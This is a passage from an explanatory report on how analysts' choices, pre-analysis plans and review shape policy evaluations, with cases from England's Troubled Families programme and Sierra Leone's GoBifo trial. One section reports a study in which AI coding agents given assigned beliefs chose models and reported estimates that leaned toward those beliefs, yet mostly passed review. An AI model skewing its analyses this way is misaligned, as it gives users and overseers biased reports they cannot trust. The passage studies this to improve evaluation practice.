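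The isolated teams result from the published coding scheme, so "choice" may be a fairer word than "error", but either way a result that depends on how four teams are coded is fragile. In Borjas and Breznau's favour, a simpler version in their supplement, which uses only the lead researcher's discipline, still shows a gap of about 0.07 with a standard error of 0.03. They also ran 883 versions of their own and found an effect in 88.2% of them, at a looser 10% significance level. The other pair of researchers found it in three of 84 versions. The two pairs reached very different results from the same file, much as the teams in the original experiment had.

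The claim about ideology is best treated as tentative, because it rests on nine anti-immigration teams and Borjas and Breznau themselves call it exploratory. Their own 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.02 to 0.15, or from a trivial effect to a huge one. Some restrictionists may also have hidden their views, since the organisers could see each person's answers. None of this affects the spread of the estimates, which neither side disputes. A ministry that hired one of these 71 teams could have received a significant effect in either direction or no significant effect, with no way of knowing that another team would disagree.

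### Analysts with assigned opinions

The experiment could not assign political views at random, so people who favour immigration may differ from people who oppose it in many other ways. Researchers can, however, give an AI system an opinion without changing anything else. Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026) did this in *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, using AI agents that write and run their own analysis code. They gave each agent a short paragraph stating a belief, such as a view for or against immigration, and told every agent to analyse the data rigorously. Each agent fitted 100 models in ten rounds and then chose one to report. They ran 20 agents for each belief on each of four questions, including the one about immigration and the welfare state.

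The agents' reported estimates leaned towards their assigned beliefs on all four questions. On immigration, the gap between the two camps was 0.020, compared with 0.028 among the human teams on Miao and colleagues' measure. A gap of 0.008 remained when the researchers shuffled the data so that immigration had no connection with attitudes.

The most useful finding for anyone writing an analysis plan is when the two camps diverged. Their results were nearly identical in the first round. The gap opened as the agents saw their estimates and decided what to try next, and it widened again when they chose which model to report. In one case, two agents with opposite beliefs both found small negative associations between immigration and support for welfare. The anti-immigration agent treated this as evidence, while the pro-immigration agent attributed it to differences between countries and moved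 on to models that adjust for them. Either response is defensible. A plan would have settled whether to adjust for countries before either agent saw an estimate.

However, fixing the quantity to estimate did not remove the gap, so a plan has to specify the sample, the adjustments and the type of model as well as the outcome.

Checking the finished reports did not help much either. AI reviewers found no major error in 137 of the 160 analyses. Miao and colleagues also had people with doctoral-level training in statistics review a sample of 40, and most of the reviewers accepted 31 of them. Each analysis took about 15 minutes and cost $1.68. An official who wants a favourable answer from a public dataset can now look for it a hundred times for about $168, and every attempt may pass review.

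The immigration figures are provisional. *Inference after coding agents* (2026) reports that a data file Miao and colleagues released was faulty, and describes rebuilding it and rerunning the experiment. The other questions, about coffee and health, social media and teenagers' mental health, and gut bacteria and weight, used different data and showed the same pattern.

Miao and colleagues suggest using agents to measure the problem they found. They collected 4,392 of the agents' analyses of the immigration question that had passed review, and defined a human result's m-value as how extreme it was among them. A result with an m-value of 0.05 is as extreme as the most extreme 5% of defensible analyses. About 13.5% of the human results fell in that group, more than twice as many as expected by chance. The central 95% of the agents' results covered a range about 2.8 times as wide as the average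 confidence interval of a single analysis. A confidence interval like the ones in the job-training pilot accounts only for chance in who ended up in which group, not for what a different analyst would have done.

The immigration question is an especially hard case, though. Immigrants weren't assigned to countries at random, so every analyst had to decide how to separate immigration from everything else that differs between countries such as Sweden and Japan. In a randomised pilot, the basic estimate is the difference between two percentages. Analysts can still disagree about how to handle missing answers or part-time jobs, but their choices can change the result much less.

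### Officials and politicians reading the same figures

Even a sound evaluation can be misread, because its readers have prior commitments too. In *Biased Policy Professionals*, Banuri, Dercon and Gauri (2019) ran experiments on staff at the World Bank and at the Department for International Development, which then managed Britain's aid. Some staff saw a small table of figures about whether a skin cream cured a rash, and others saw the same figures presented as evidence on whether minimum wage laws reduce poverty. About 65% read the table correctly when it was about skin cream, but only about 45% did when it was about minimum wages. The mistakes were correlated with the staff's political views.

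Tables like this are easy to misread. In an invented example, 200 of the 300 people who used a cream got better, as did 80 of the 100 who did not use it. The users did worse, with 67% recovering compared with 80% of the others, but most people need a moment to notice this because 200 is the larger number. A reader who already believes the cream works has less reason to work out the percentages, and the same is probably true of a reader who believes in minimum wages.

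Politicians also misread data that conflict with their views. Baekgaard, Christensen and colleagues (2019), in *The Role of Evidence in Politics*, showed 954 Danish politicians satisfaction figures for two service providers and asked which had done better. When the researchers labelled one provider as public and the other as private, the answers depended on what the politicians already thought about privatisation. Roughly nine in ten answered correctly when the figures suited their views, compared with about half when they did not. The researchers expected more evidence to reduce the influence of prior attitudes, but it increased it.

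Christensen and Moynihan (2020), in *Motivated reasoning and policy information*, asked people to justify their answers, which ought to make them think harder. Politicians who had to do this relied more on their existing attitudes and less on the figures, and they resisted correction more than members of the public did. This may be because politicians argue for a living and so are better at finding reasons for their views.

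These were survey questions about invented figures, and nothing depended on the answers. A minister making a real decision also has advisers who can do the subtraction. But the results do support publishing a success threshold, like the one for the job-training pilot, because checking a result against it takes little interpretation. The Danish result on extra evidence is a reason to put the verdict on the first page, since a long report with forty tables gives a committed reader more places to find a number that supports their view.

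### A favourable method can go on file too

A registered plan stops evaluators from choosing a method because of the result it gave, but they can still choose one because of the result it will probably give. A ministry that wants its training scheme to succeed could register a plan that counts one hour of paid work a week as employment and measures employment while a temporary wage subsidy is still running. The plan could even include Campbell's ironic comparison of finishers with dropouts. An evaluator who wants the scheme to fail could measure employment after two months, when many trainees have only just started looking for a job. The evaluators could time-stamp either plan, follow it exactly and publish everything.

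Somebody therefore has to read the plan before the programme starts and object to it. There is some evidence that this works. In the immigration experiment, four or five other participants rated each team's method from a description, without seeing its results or knowing whose it was, and they rated moderate teams' methods highest. Borjas and Breznau report that these methods scored 0.35 standard deviations above the average, while those of anti-immigration teams scored 0.03 above it and those of pro-immigration teams 0.33 below it. These are raw scores, so they don't depend on the disputed controls for discipline. The reviewers may only have been rewarding familiar methods, and Borjas and Breznau acknowledge that an unconventional model could be closer to the truth.

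The reviewers of the AI agents' reports passed nearly all of them, but their task was different. They checked each analysis separately for serious mistakes. A biased plan often contains no mistake, so a ministry should ask its reviewers which reasonable alternatives the plan leaves out and whether any would be likely to give a different answer.

Reviewers' political views can also affect their judgments. Borjas and Breznau describe two experiments in which researchers judged studies that were identical except for the conclusion. Left-leaning psychologists preferred a paper in which student activists were better adjusted than other students. Norwegian researchers thought more highly of a research design when its findings had left-liberal implications. When journals grant in-principle acceptance, they review a plan before any results exist, so the conclusion can't sway reviewers. Reviewers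 can still guess what a method will show, so they should include someone who expects the programme to fail.

The ministry could ask this critic which choices they would change and what result would persuade them that the scheme works. Where the two sides can't agree, the plan can include both analyses and state in advance what happens if they conflict. Suppose the ministry wants to count part-time work and the critic wants to count only full-time jobs. If training clears the 3-point threshold on both measures, the critic would have little reason to object. If it clears only one, the plan could call the result inconclusive. This process takes more time before launch. A critic who only wants the programme to end could also demand a test that no scheme would pass, so the ministry would need an outsider to settle disputes.

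Experts don't always agree on which methods are reasonable. In an exchange about a different study, Auspurg argued that results become more reliable when researchers restrict themselves to "justified" models. Ganslmeier and Vlandas (2025) answer in *Reply to Auspurg* that what counts as justified is heavily disputed, and that the type of model she recommends can make bias worse. Review by an opponent can't settle such a dispute in general, but it can get two people who disagree to accept one method for one programme before either knows whom that choice will favour.

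A ministry also needs reviewers who oppose its policy. Nearly half of the researchers in the immigration experiment chose one of the two most liberal answers on immigration law, and 7.7% chose one of the restrictive ones. Three reviewers picked at random from that group would most likely have included nobody who wanted tougher laws. To find opponents of a job-training scheme, a ministry might have to look outside universities, perhaps to employers who have refused to hire the trainees or officials who closed the last scheme.

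## England's Troubled Families programme

Before launching the Troubled Families programme in 2012, the British government wrote down exactly what would count as success, but its criteria involved no comparison group. Three years later it announced a 99% success rate, though the programme's own evaluators could not show that it had made any difference.

After riots in parts of England in August 2011, the prime minister, David Cameron, promised to "turn around" the lives of 120,000 troubled families by 2015. Six departments pledged £448 million, according to *The Troubled Families programme* (2016), a briefing by the National Audit Office, Parliament's spending watchdog. Councils started work in April 2012. The Department for Communities and Local Government, which ran the programme, let councils choose their methods but encouraged them to give each family a keyworker, who would work with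 the whole family and the agencies involved with it.

The target of 120,000 families was set before the programme existed. Louise Casey, the official in charge, told MPs in the Public Accounts Committee's *Oral evidence* (2016) that there was no programme in place when Cameron made his pledge. The figure came from an old survey of families with at least five of seven disadvantages, such as overcrowded housing, low income or a mother with mental health problems. Crime and truancy were central to the programme but were not among the seven. The department still divided the figure into quotas for 152 councils, which totalled 117,910 families.

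### How a family was "turned around"

A family qualified automatically if it had all three of the listed problems: crime or antisocial behaviour, a child excluded or often absent from school, and an adult on out-of-work benefits. Two were enough if the family also cost the public a lot or had serious health problems. The department published its payment rules in March 2012, before the first family joined. A council could declare a family turned around in either of two ways:

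1. Each child had fewer than three exclusions and less than 15% unauthorised absence over the last three terms, antisocial behaviour in the family had fallen by 60% in six months, and youth offending had fallen by a third in six months. Only the measures relevant to the family applied.
2. An adult had moved off out-of-work benefits and stayed in work for 13 or 26 weeks, depending on the benefit.

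The department paid councils up to £4,000 per family. In the first year, it paid £3,200 of this when a council took the family on and £800 if the council succeeded with them. By the third year, it paid £1,600 at the start and £2,400 for success.

These rules are precise enough that two programmers applying them would probably agree on most families. But they cover only part of a family's life. Under the first rule, the parents could still be out of work and violent towards each other. Councils did not have to show that improvements lasted beyond the period the rules required.

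The rules also included a guess about what would have happened without the programme. Bate and Bellis (2019) explain in *The Troubled Families Programme (England)*, a briefing for MPs, that the department expected existing services to turn around one family in six, so it paid for only five in every six. This is a crude version of the last item on Halberstadt's list, a forecast of what would happen without the policy. But the department built the guess into its payments without measuring whether it was right.

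### 116,654 successes

In June 2015 the department announced that councils had turned around 116,654 of the 117,910 families, or 98.9%. About nine in ten of these families qualified under the rule on crime and schooling, and the rest under the rule on work. Of the 152 councils, 132 reported a success rate of 100%.

One reason for this result is that the department measured successes against each council's quota rather than the number of families the council had tried to help. It had encouraged councils to take on extra families in case some failed, but it did not collect figures on the extras or the failures. If a council with a quota of 1,000 worked with 1,400 families and turned around 1,000 of them, its true success rate would be 71%, but its published rate would be 100%. Jonathan Portes, an economist at the National Institute of Economic and Social Research (NIESR), criticised the figures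 after noticing that Manchester had a quota of 2,385 and had turned around exactly 2,385.

Councils assessed their own results, but invalid claims explain little of the total they reported. The department checked 2,367 claims and found 115 of them invalid, about 5%, so most councils seem to have followed the rules.

The bigger problem is that families joined when things were going badly. A council might choose a family because a teenager had committed an offence in the past year, but many teenagers who offend one year do not offend the next. The same problem arose with Connecticut's traffic deaths after the record year of 1955.

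The claimed savings also lacked a comparison group. In March 2015 the department said the programme had saved taxpayers an estimated £1.2 billion. It had compared what families in seven councils cost public services in the year before joining the programme and the year after. The average fall was £11,200, which the department multiplied by the 105,671 families helped by then. But the savings ranged from £4,740 per family in Derbyshire to £48,724 in Staffordshire, and without Staffordshire the simple average is about £8,000. The total also left out the cost of the programme. When 67 councils later supplied figures, the estimate fell to £7,050 per family, still without a comparison group.

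### What the evaluators found

The department had also commissioned an independent evaluation, led by the research consultancy Ecorys, in which NIESR estimated the programme's effect from official records. *National Evaluation of the Troubled Families Programme* (Bewley, George and colleagues, 2016) linked data from 56 councils, covering about a quarter of the families, to national records on schooling, crime, benefits and employment.

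The comparison group consisted mainly of families who fell just short of qualifying. These families differed from the participants, so the researchers used propensity score matching. This method estimates how likely each person was to join, based on records of their benefits, work, offending and so on, and then compares participants with non-participants who were about equally likely to join. It works only if the records capture every important difference between the two groups. As a second check, the researchers compared families who joined early with families still waiting to join.

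Both methods gave similar results. A year after joining, 46.3% of adults in the programme were claiming out-of-work benefits, against 46.5% of the matched group. The 95% confidence interval for the difference ran from a fall of 2.1 percentage points to a rise of 1.5. The researchers also found no effect on employment, and no consistent effect on school absence, children's welfare or offending. They had tested several hundred hypotheses, so they expected some significant results by chance. They found a few, some favourable and some not, but none persisted when they changed the method.

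The department set no threshold for the programme's effect, so officials could say that the programme's benefits were unproven. If the department had defined success as a 3-point reduction in the benefit rate, the result would have been a failure rather than inconclusive.

Bewley and colleagues warned that much of the councils' data was poor, and they had to assume that anyone missing from the employment records was out of work. Random errors in the records of who had joined the programme would tend to hide a real effect. The follow-up lasted only 12 to 18 months, and some families were still receiving help when it ended. However, the researchers thought any bias in which areas and people the data covered was more likely to make the programme look better than it was.

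Portes, one of the report's four authors, had publicly mocked the government's figures a year and a half before the report came out, so he plainly had a prior view. But Susan Purdon and Caroline Bryson separately analysed a survey of families and also found no significant effect on employment, school attendance or antisocial behaviour.

In the survey, participants were more likely than the comparison families to say that they were managing financially, that their worst problems were behind them and that they felt positive about the future. Their reported debts were no lower. People who have had a sympathetic keyworker for a year may give more positive answers, and the records showed no matching change in work or benefits. Rutter, in *Troubled Families takeaways*, a comment for the Institute for Government, notes that it would take a long time to see whether these feelings led to less demand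 for public services.

### The late report and the hearing

The department first expected findings in early 2014 and then planned to publish in late 2015. In August 2016 the BBC's *Newsnight* reported that the department had suppressed the evaluation, part of which had found "no discernible impact". The department published the reports, 765 pages in all, on the evening of 17 October 2016, less than 48 hours before MPs on the Public Accounts Committee were due to question officials about them.

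Melanie Dawes, the department's most senior official, denied that anyone had suppressed the work. She said that interim findings in the summer of 2015 had revealed serious problems with the data, and that the department had asked Anna Vignoles, a Cambridge academic, to review the analysis. The MP Bridget Phillipson told her it looked as though officials were "bashing the report because it was inconvenient". Dawes said she could see why it looked that way. She also said that ministers had decided when to publish but had no say over the content.

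Her account is plausible, since the evaluators also complained about the data. But the department had been less careful with favourable results. It published the £1.2 billion figure, based on seven councils, more than a year before it released an evaluation based on 56.

Vignoles had advised that the evaluation could not prove any improvement was due to the programme, which was different from showing that the programme had no impact. Dawes and Casey relied heavily on this distinction. Casey said nobody disputed that more than 116,000 families now had fewer problems, and she cited a 77% reduction in police call-outs, another before-and-after comparison. Dawes argued that paying by results had made councils and other agencies work towards clear outcomes for the first time. The evaluators did find that councils and job centres worked together better. When the committee's chair mentioned the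 success rate of nearly 100%, Dawes replied, "In fact, we have never said that." She also said that the savings figures were gross and that the department was not claiming net savings.

In its report of 20 December 2016, the committee called the delay unacceptable and said the department had not demonstrated genuine savings. It also found that payment by results had led some councils to move families through quickly, perhaps at the expense of good support. HuffPost's *Claims Government 'Turned Around' Lives Of Troubled Families Misleading, MPs Say* quotes the committee's view that "turned around" was misleading because it implied lasting change, when the rules measured only short-term outcomes. According to HM Treasury's *Treasury Minutes* (2017), the government accepted every recommendation and said it had already implemented all but one.

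### Why fixed criteria were not enough

The department published its definition of success in advance, and officials did not change it after seeing the results. Councils applied that definition, which produced the 99% figure. Setting the definition in advance made the figure more misleading, because it looked like the outcome of a fair test.

The rule could not separate families who met the criteria because of the programme from those who would have met them anyway. Suppose, as an invented example, that a council takes on 1,000 families, of whom 800 would have met the criteria without help, and the programme raises this to 820. The council reports 820 successes, but the programme changed the result for only 20 families. At the third-year rates, ignoring the one-in-six deduction, the department would pay about £3.6 million, or £178,000 for each of those 20.

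Besides the payments, councils had another reason to report success: those that had turned around the most families could join the next phase early, while those below three-quarters of their quota had to wait. Stephen Crossley of the Centre for Crime and Justice Studies worried that some councils were searching their records for families who had already improved and claiming payment for them. If so, the rules encouraged a poor use of public money. The evaluators thought the department should have required councils to show that the programme had caused the results, as some other schemes did. One way to do this is to have an independent assessor judge the outcomes against a comparison group before anyone pays.

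The department could have had a good comparison group at little cost. Councils took on families over three years, so many families had to wait, and a lottery could have decided the order, as Campbell suggested for national reforms. Some councils could reasonably have objected that they took the neediest families first, but they could still have drawn lots among families with similar problems.

It also needed to commit to a publication date. In June 2014, when MPs asked for evidence of value for money, the government mentioned the evaluation but gave no timetable and did not commit to publishing the results. Current British registration rules are meant to prevent this.

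Even an evaluation delivered on time would have come too late to inform the main decision, because the Treasury announced in June 2013, months before the first findings were due, that it would extend the programme to 400,000 more families. Rutter argues that the government should have tried the approach in a few places before spending so much on it. She also fears that ministers will draw the wrong lesson, that they could have claimed success if they had not commissioned an independent evaluation.

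### The second phase, 2015 to 2020

The second evaluation was much stronger. All participating councils agreed to supply data, and analysts could follow families for up to five years before and after they received help. A law passed in 2016 requires ministers to report to Parliament every year on the families' progress. Outside academics advised on the methods, but this time the department's own analysts measured the impact.

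The Ministry of Housing, Communities and Local Government's *National Evaluation of the Troubled Families Programme 2015* (2019), from the renamed department, describes both how participants changed over the two years after joining and how they compared with a matched group:

| Outcome | Change among participants | Compared with matched group |
|---|---|---|
| Children in care | Rose | Lower |
| Children on a child protection plan | Fell | Higher for 18 months, then no difference |
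| Children officially "in need" | Fell | No difference |
| Convictions, aged 10 to 17 | Fell | Lower |
| Convictions, adults | Fell | No difference |
| Adults on Jobseeker's Allowance | Fell | No difference for 18 months, then lower |

Under the first phase's approach, the fall in child protection plans would have counted as a success and the rise in children in care as a failure. Comparing participants with similar families outside the programme reversed both conclusions. More participants' children went into care than before, but fewer than in the comparison group. Keyworkers who visit every week may notice dangers that others miss, which could explain why participants had more protection plans than the comparison group.

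The ministry estimated that every £1 spent produced £2.28 of benefits, mostly from fewer children in care and fewer young people in custody. The research team of the Greater Manchester Combined Authority, whose member councils had received money from the programme, did the calculation. The figure is probably too high because the calculation used only statistically significant estimates, which tend to overstate the true effect. It also left out outcomes that the matching did not cover. As in the first phase, the matching depended on how complete the records were.

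The evaluation improved, but the payment criteria became looser. Councils now earned £800 when a family made "significant and sustained progress", which each council defined in its own plan. The department said this plan should be a "live document". The evaluation's measures were broader and partly fixed in advance, but there were more than 60 of them, so a few false positives were likely. The government's published list of improvements included no primary outcome or success threshold. The ministry could not yet estimate the effect on school attendance, one of the programme's main aims.

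The ministry now published both the number of families enrolled and the number of successes. By March 2019 councils had claimed success for 192,256 of 380,426 families, or 51%, although some were still receiving help. The first major comparisons with similar families came out that month, when the programme had enrolled 95% of the families it was meant to reach.

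## The GoBifo programme in Sierra Leone

Casey, Glennerster and Miguel had 334 outcomes to choose from in their study of village aid in Sierra Leone. As with the several hundred hypotheses tested in the Troubled Families evaluation, some could be expected to look significant by chance. The three economists had agreed with the programme's managers beforehand what the aid was supposed to change. *Reshaping Institutions* (2012) also uses their own data to show what they could have reported without that agreement.

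GoBifo means "move forward" in Krio, the country's common language. The government launched the programme after the civil war of 1991 to 2002, with money from the World Bank. It followed community-driven development, in which donors give villages a grant, let the villagers choose and run the projects, and require them to include people whom local leaders usually ignore. The World Bank had spent about $50 billion on such programmes in the previous ten years.

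Each village received $4,667, or about $100 per household, and spent it on things like latrines, school repairs, seed, goats, and training in carpentry or soap-making. In return, the village had to set up a development committee and open a bank account with a woman among its three signatories. The programme required evidence that women and people under 35 were taking part before it released each instalment. A member of staff spent about one day a week in each village, or roughly six months over three and a half years. The programme spent about as much on training, management and monitoring as it did on grants.

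The training was meant to change how villages made decisions. In the researchers' 2005 survey of the villages, 59% of the men who had been to a community meeting had spoken at it, compared with 29% of the women.

A lottery chose 118 of 236 villages for the programme, and the other 118 formed the comparison group. Enumerators interviewed 12 households in each village, 2,832 in all, in 2005 and again in 2009. All the chosen villages took part, and none of the others did.

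### What the researchers fixed, and when

In October 2005, before the first survey and the lottery, the researchers and the project team agreed on a list of hypotheses. The project team was particularly interested in "social capital", a term the researchers considered too vague. If it had stayed undefined, the project team could have responded to a disappointing result by saying that the researchers had measured the wrong kind.

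The researchers did not file the full pre-analysis plan until August 2009, when clerks were still entering the follow-up data. They filed it with the Abdul Latif Jameel Poverty Action Lab (J-PAL), a research centre that specialises in randomised trials. In March 2010 they filed a supplement covering outcomes from a surprise visit to the villages. The delay let them use what they had learned in the field. For example, their 2005 survey had left out business training as a way to spend a grant, but many villages turned out to want it.

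The 2009 plan contained 11 hypotheses. The researchers had kept all those from 2005 and added one on political and social attitudes. While writing the article, they added a twelfth, on whether staff had carried out the programme properly, using outcomes that were already in the plan. They labelled it as an addition and reported the statistical corrections both with and without it.

Casey and colleagues acknowledge weaknesses in their plan. They think future researchers should file before the follow-up survey begins. Their plan also listed several ways to run the analysis without saying which was the main one, although all of them gave much the same results. The hypotheses, such as "Participation in GoBifo increases trust", gave a direction but no size, so readers could not tell how large an increase would make the programme worth its cost.

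### From 334 outcomes to twelve tests

The plan assigned every outcome to a hypothesis and combined the outcomes under each one into an index, as EGAP's guide describes. The researchers filled in missing values with the average for the village's own group, gave every outcome equal weight, and compared the two groups of villages on each index. The grouping had to be in the plan because otherwise a researcher could move outcomes between indices afterwards until one index became significant.

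With equal weights, a topic counts five times if the survey asks about it in five slightly different ways. The researchers therefore repeated the analysis with a method that gives less weight to outcomes that closely track each other, and reached the same conclusions. The main indices excluded outcomes that could be measured only in some villages, such as latrine quality, leaving 184 of the 334.

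Even with 12 tests instead of 334, there would be a 46% chance of at least one false positive at the 5% level if the tests were independent and the programme did nothing. The researchers used a correction developed by the statisticians Peter Westfall and Stanley Young, which adjusts each hypothesis's p-value. A p-value is the probability of a result at least as large as the observed one if the programme did nothing. A computer generates many versions of the data in which the programme has no effect, and records the smallest p-value among all the hypotheses in each version. The adjusted p-value for the strongest real result is the share of versions whose smallest p-value is no larger than that result's original p-value. The procedure then removes that hypothesis and repeats the comparison for the next strongest. The simulated data preserve the correlations between outcomes, so this correction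 is usually less severe than Bonferroni's.

The index for participation in local governance had a p-value of 0.045, which would pass the usual 5% test if it were the only hypothesis. After adjusting for all twelve hypotheses, the p-value was 0.315. A Bonferroni correction, which here amounts to multiplying by twelve, would have given 0.54. The apparent gain also came largely from outcomes that the programme itself had required, such as the existence of a village committee.

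For individual outcomes, the researchers also reported a milder correction that controls the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of false positives among the results declared significant. This correction is useful for finding leads to follow up, but the stricter method, which limits the chance of even one false positive, is better suited to judging the programme.

### Better latrines, same meetings

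By 2009 GoBifo had improved the villages' facilities. In the comparison group, 46% of villages had a development committee and 8% had a bank account. The programme raised these shares by 40 and 71 percentage points respectively. It also raised the share with functioning latrines by 21 points and the share with midwife posts by 17 points, and increased the number of small traders by about 30%. While writing the article, the researchers grouped the three hypotheses about implementation, public goods and economic welfare into one family, which they nicknamed "hardware". The combined effect was 0.298 standard deviations, with a standard error of 0.031.

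The other nine hypotheses, the "software", covered collective action, the influence of women and young people, trust, and similar matters. Their combined effect was 0.028 SD (95% confidence interval −0.012 to 0.068). The two families were not in the plan, so the researchers gave them less weight than the twelve indices.

Surveys may be a poor way to measure things like democratic habits, so the researchers also gave the villages real decisions to make around the time the programme ended. Each village received six vouchers for building materials. A voucher was worth about $17, but only if the villagers added $33 of their own. Redeeming a voucher was always worthwhile, because the villagers could resell the materials at a profit. If GoBifo had taught villages to organise themselves, its villages should have redeemed more vouchers. 62 GoBifo villages and 64 comparison villages redeemed vouchers.

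Enumerators also offered each village a choice between a carton of batteries and bags of salt, then stood back and recorded who spoke. On average, 25 women came to the meeting and two spoke, and the number who spoke was no higher in GoBifo villages. Finally, the researchers gave each village a plastic tarpaulin and returned unannounced five months later to see who was using it. Most villages, with or without GoBifo, had put the tarpaulin to public use, such as drying rice, although the researchers had expected village leaders to keep some of the tarpaulins for themselves.

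### Two false stories from the same data

The researchers then imagined that they had no plan and could pick whichever institutional outcomes they liked. They found enough significant results to support two articles with opposite conclusions. Some of their examples are below.

| Story | Outcome | Comparison villages | Difference with GoBifo |
|---|---|---|---|
| GoBifo weakened institutions | Everybody had an equal say over the tarpaulin | 51% | −11 points |
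| | Village could show the tarpaulin to the researchers | 84% | −12 points |
| | Respondent would like to join the village committee | 36% | −4 points |
| | Respondent voted in the 2008 local election | 85% | −4 points |
| GoBifo strengthened institutions | Someone took minutes at the last community meeting | 30% | +14 points |
| | Respondent belongs to a women's group | 24% | +6 points |
| | Respondent agrees that young people can be good leaders | 76% | +4 points |
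| | Respondent knows the year of the next general election | 19% | +4 points |

Each story has a plausible explanation. In the negative version, years of compulsory meetings exhausted people, who then neglected the tarpaulin and lost interest in politics. In the positive version, running projects together gave villagers democratic habits that spread to the rest of village life. The estimates in the table are actual results, all significant at the 10% level or better. A reviewer who saw only one half of the table would have little reason to object.

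The full set of results supports neither story. The two hypotheses with the most outcomes, on collective action and on the inclusion of marginalised groups, together involved 144 tests. Fourteen were significant at the 5% level, seven in each direction. Chance alone would produce about seven in total on average, though false positives tend to cluster when outcomes are related.

Miguel, in *A pre-analysis plan example*, recalls that the World Bank ran a qualitative study of GoBifo at the same time and found much more positive effects. The two studies used very different methods, and interviews can pick up changes that a survey misses. But the World Bank study had no registered plan, so readers can't check whether its researchers reported selectively, as they can with the economists' study.

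### The return after eleven years

Some critics thought four years was too short for village institutions to change, and others questioned the statistics. The economists Michael Anderson and Jeremy Magruder reanalysed the 2009 data with a method better at detecting small effects and found gains on several institutional outcomes, spread across the hypotheses. Partly in response, the original researchers went back to all 236 villages in 2016, 11 years after the launch, with a newly registered plan.

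Casey, Glennerster and colleagues (2023), in *Long-Run Effects of Aid*, report the effects in both years:

| Outcomes | Effect in 2009 (SD) | Effect in 2016 (SD) |
|---|---|---|
| All "hardware" | 0.298 | 0.204 |
| Implementation (committees, plans, bank accounts) | 0.703 | 0.253 |
| Local public goods | 0.204 | 0.228 |
| Economic welfare | 0.376 | 0.240 |
| All "software" | 0.028 | 0.066 |

In 2016, GoBifo villages had on average 3.5 of 12 standard facilities, such as a school, a well or a grain store, in working order, and comparison villages had 2.5. That gap was almost the same as in 2009, but the gap in the share of villages with a committee had shrunk from 40 percentage points to 17. From 2010 the programme gave 60 of the 118 GoBifo villages $1,300 each on top of the original grants and kept staff on the payroll, so the 2016 figures reflect about $5 million of spending in all.

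In 2016 the institutional effect was statistically significant but still small, and the researchers doubt that it matters much in practice. They could not say whether it had grown since 2009, because the 2016 survey did not include household interviews and so covered fewer outcomes. When they recalculated the 2009 effect using only the outcomes that both surveys measured in the same way, it was 0.086 SD and statistically significant. The original finding of no effect therefore depended partly on which outcomes were in the index, even though the researchers had fixed that list in advance. All these estimates are below a tenth of a standard deviation, so the practical conclusion is the same.

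The 2014 Ebola epidemic allowed a test of village institutions that nobody had planned in 2005. GoBifo villages were slightly more likely to have passed local rules about the disease (by 4 percentage points, from 91%), but their residents knew no more about it, and none of the differences was statistically significant after correction for multiple tests.

### Who forecast the results best?

Before analysing the 2016 data, the researchers asked 126 people to predict the results. The forecasters included policymakers in Sierra Leone, staff of the World Bank and similar agencies, academics, and economics students in Sierra Leone and in rich countries. For each hypothesis, they used a slider to predict an effect between −0.5 and +0.5 standard deviations. They also predicted how many comparison villages would enter a competition, run by the district councils, for twenty grants of $2,500. Entry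 required a fairly technical three-page proposal.

| Question | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Effect on infrastructure and the economy | 0.218 SD (all forecasters) | 0.204 SD |
| Effect on institutions | about 0.25 SD (policymakers and students in Sierra Leone) | 0.066 SD |
| | 0.095 SD (all forecasters) | |
| | 0.008 SD (the study's authors) | |
| Comparison villages entering the competition | 36% (all forecasters) | 98% |

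The average forecast for infrastructure was almost exactly right, but individual answers ranged from zero to 0.5. On institutions, the Sierra Leoneans predicted nearly four times the actual effect, while policymakers and students in rich countries were about right on average. Academics were too pessimistic, and 11 of the 23 predicted exactly zero, which lies outside the confidence interval. The researchers who ran the study, and who had published the finding of no effect in 2012, were also too pessimistic.

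In the competition, 98% of villages entered, and no forecaster predicted a rate close to that. One thought $2,500 was too little for villages to bother applying.

The groups' forecasts may not be fully comparable. Only 39% of the invited policymakers in rich countries finished the survey, against 84% of academics, so the policymakers who did may have been unusually well informed. The scale may also have misled people with little statistical training. A Sierra Leonean official who moved the slider to 0.25 may have meant "a moderate improvement". Forecasts in percentage points, such as the share of women who speak at meetings, would have been fairer to officials and easier for a minister to use.

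The optimism could still matter, because these officials help decide whether such programmes continue. It does little harm if they support the programmes mainly for the latrines and wells, but more if they hope to change village politics, which the programme barely does. The researchers gave the 2009 findings to randomly chosen forecasters, who then made better predictions about institutions, so telling people about earlier results seems to help.

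### How well do plans work elsewhere?

The GoBifo researchers wrote a careful plan and published a full account of how they used it. In *Pre-Analysis Plans*, Ofosu and Posner (2023) examined how typical this is. They read 195 plans filed with EGAP and the American Economic Association between 2011 and 2016, mostly for field and survey experiments, and compared 93 of them with the papers that followed. They used Olken's two-programmer test to judge whether a plan defined its outcomes clearly.

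Most plans were clear about the main things and vague about the rest:

| Item | Share of plans that specified it |
|---|---|
| Clear hypotheses | 90% |
| Main outcome, clearly enough for Olken's test | 77% |
| Exact statistical model | 68% |
| How to calculate standard errors | 37% |
| What to do about missing data | 25% |
| What to do if people do not follow their assigned treatment | 13% |
| What to do about extreme values | 8% |

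Many plans also listed too many hypotheses. About 29% had more than twenty, and only 29% of plans with more than five committed to correcting for multiple tests. Without a correction, researchers with fifty hypotheses in their plan can cherry-pick results almost as freely as researchers with no plan.

Only 61% of the papers reported every main hypothesis in the plan. Ofosu and Posner think that length limits and requests from editors explain many of the omissions, but readers still miss those results. In 18% of the papers, researchers tested hypotheses that were not in the plan, and in 82% of those papers they did not disclose this. Researchers disclosed changes to their statistical model in one case out of fourteen.

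Journals did little to check papers against their plans. In a 2018 survey of researchers, 39% said a journal reviewer had ever mentioned their plan, and only 28% of those who used plans had ever submitted one with a paper. Most respondents still thought the work was worthwhile. About a quarter typically spent more than a month on a plan, but eight in ten said that writing one had led them to improve their study.

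These figures can't show whether plans make research more reliable, because researchers who file plans probably differ from those who don't. They also come from an early period, and research practice may have improved since. But the figures suggest that a ministry should pay someone to compare the final report with the plan, line by line, because academic reviewers rarely do this without being asked.

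### Results that were not in the plan

Even a very long plan will miss something. The plan for a study of health insurance in Oregon ran to 159 pages for a 50-page article, and the researchers filed ten more plans in the following years. In a 2023 survey of economists who run experiments, 83% approved of deviations from a plan that researchers disclose, but respondents disagreed widely about how far researchers should be allowed to deviate.

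Sarfati and Vilfort (2025), in *"Post" Pre-Analysis Plans*, propose a way to calculate how much weight to give an unplanned result. They assume that researchers report such a result only if the data come out a certain way. The usual confidence interval doesn't account for this, even when the researchers are honest.

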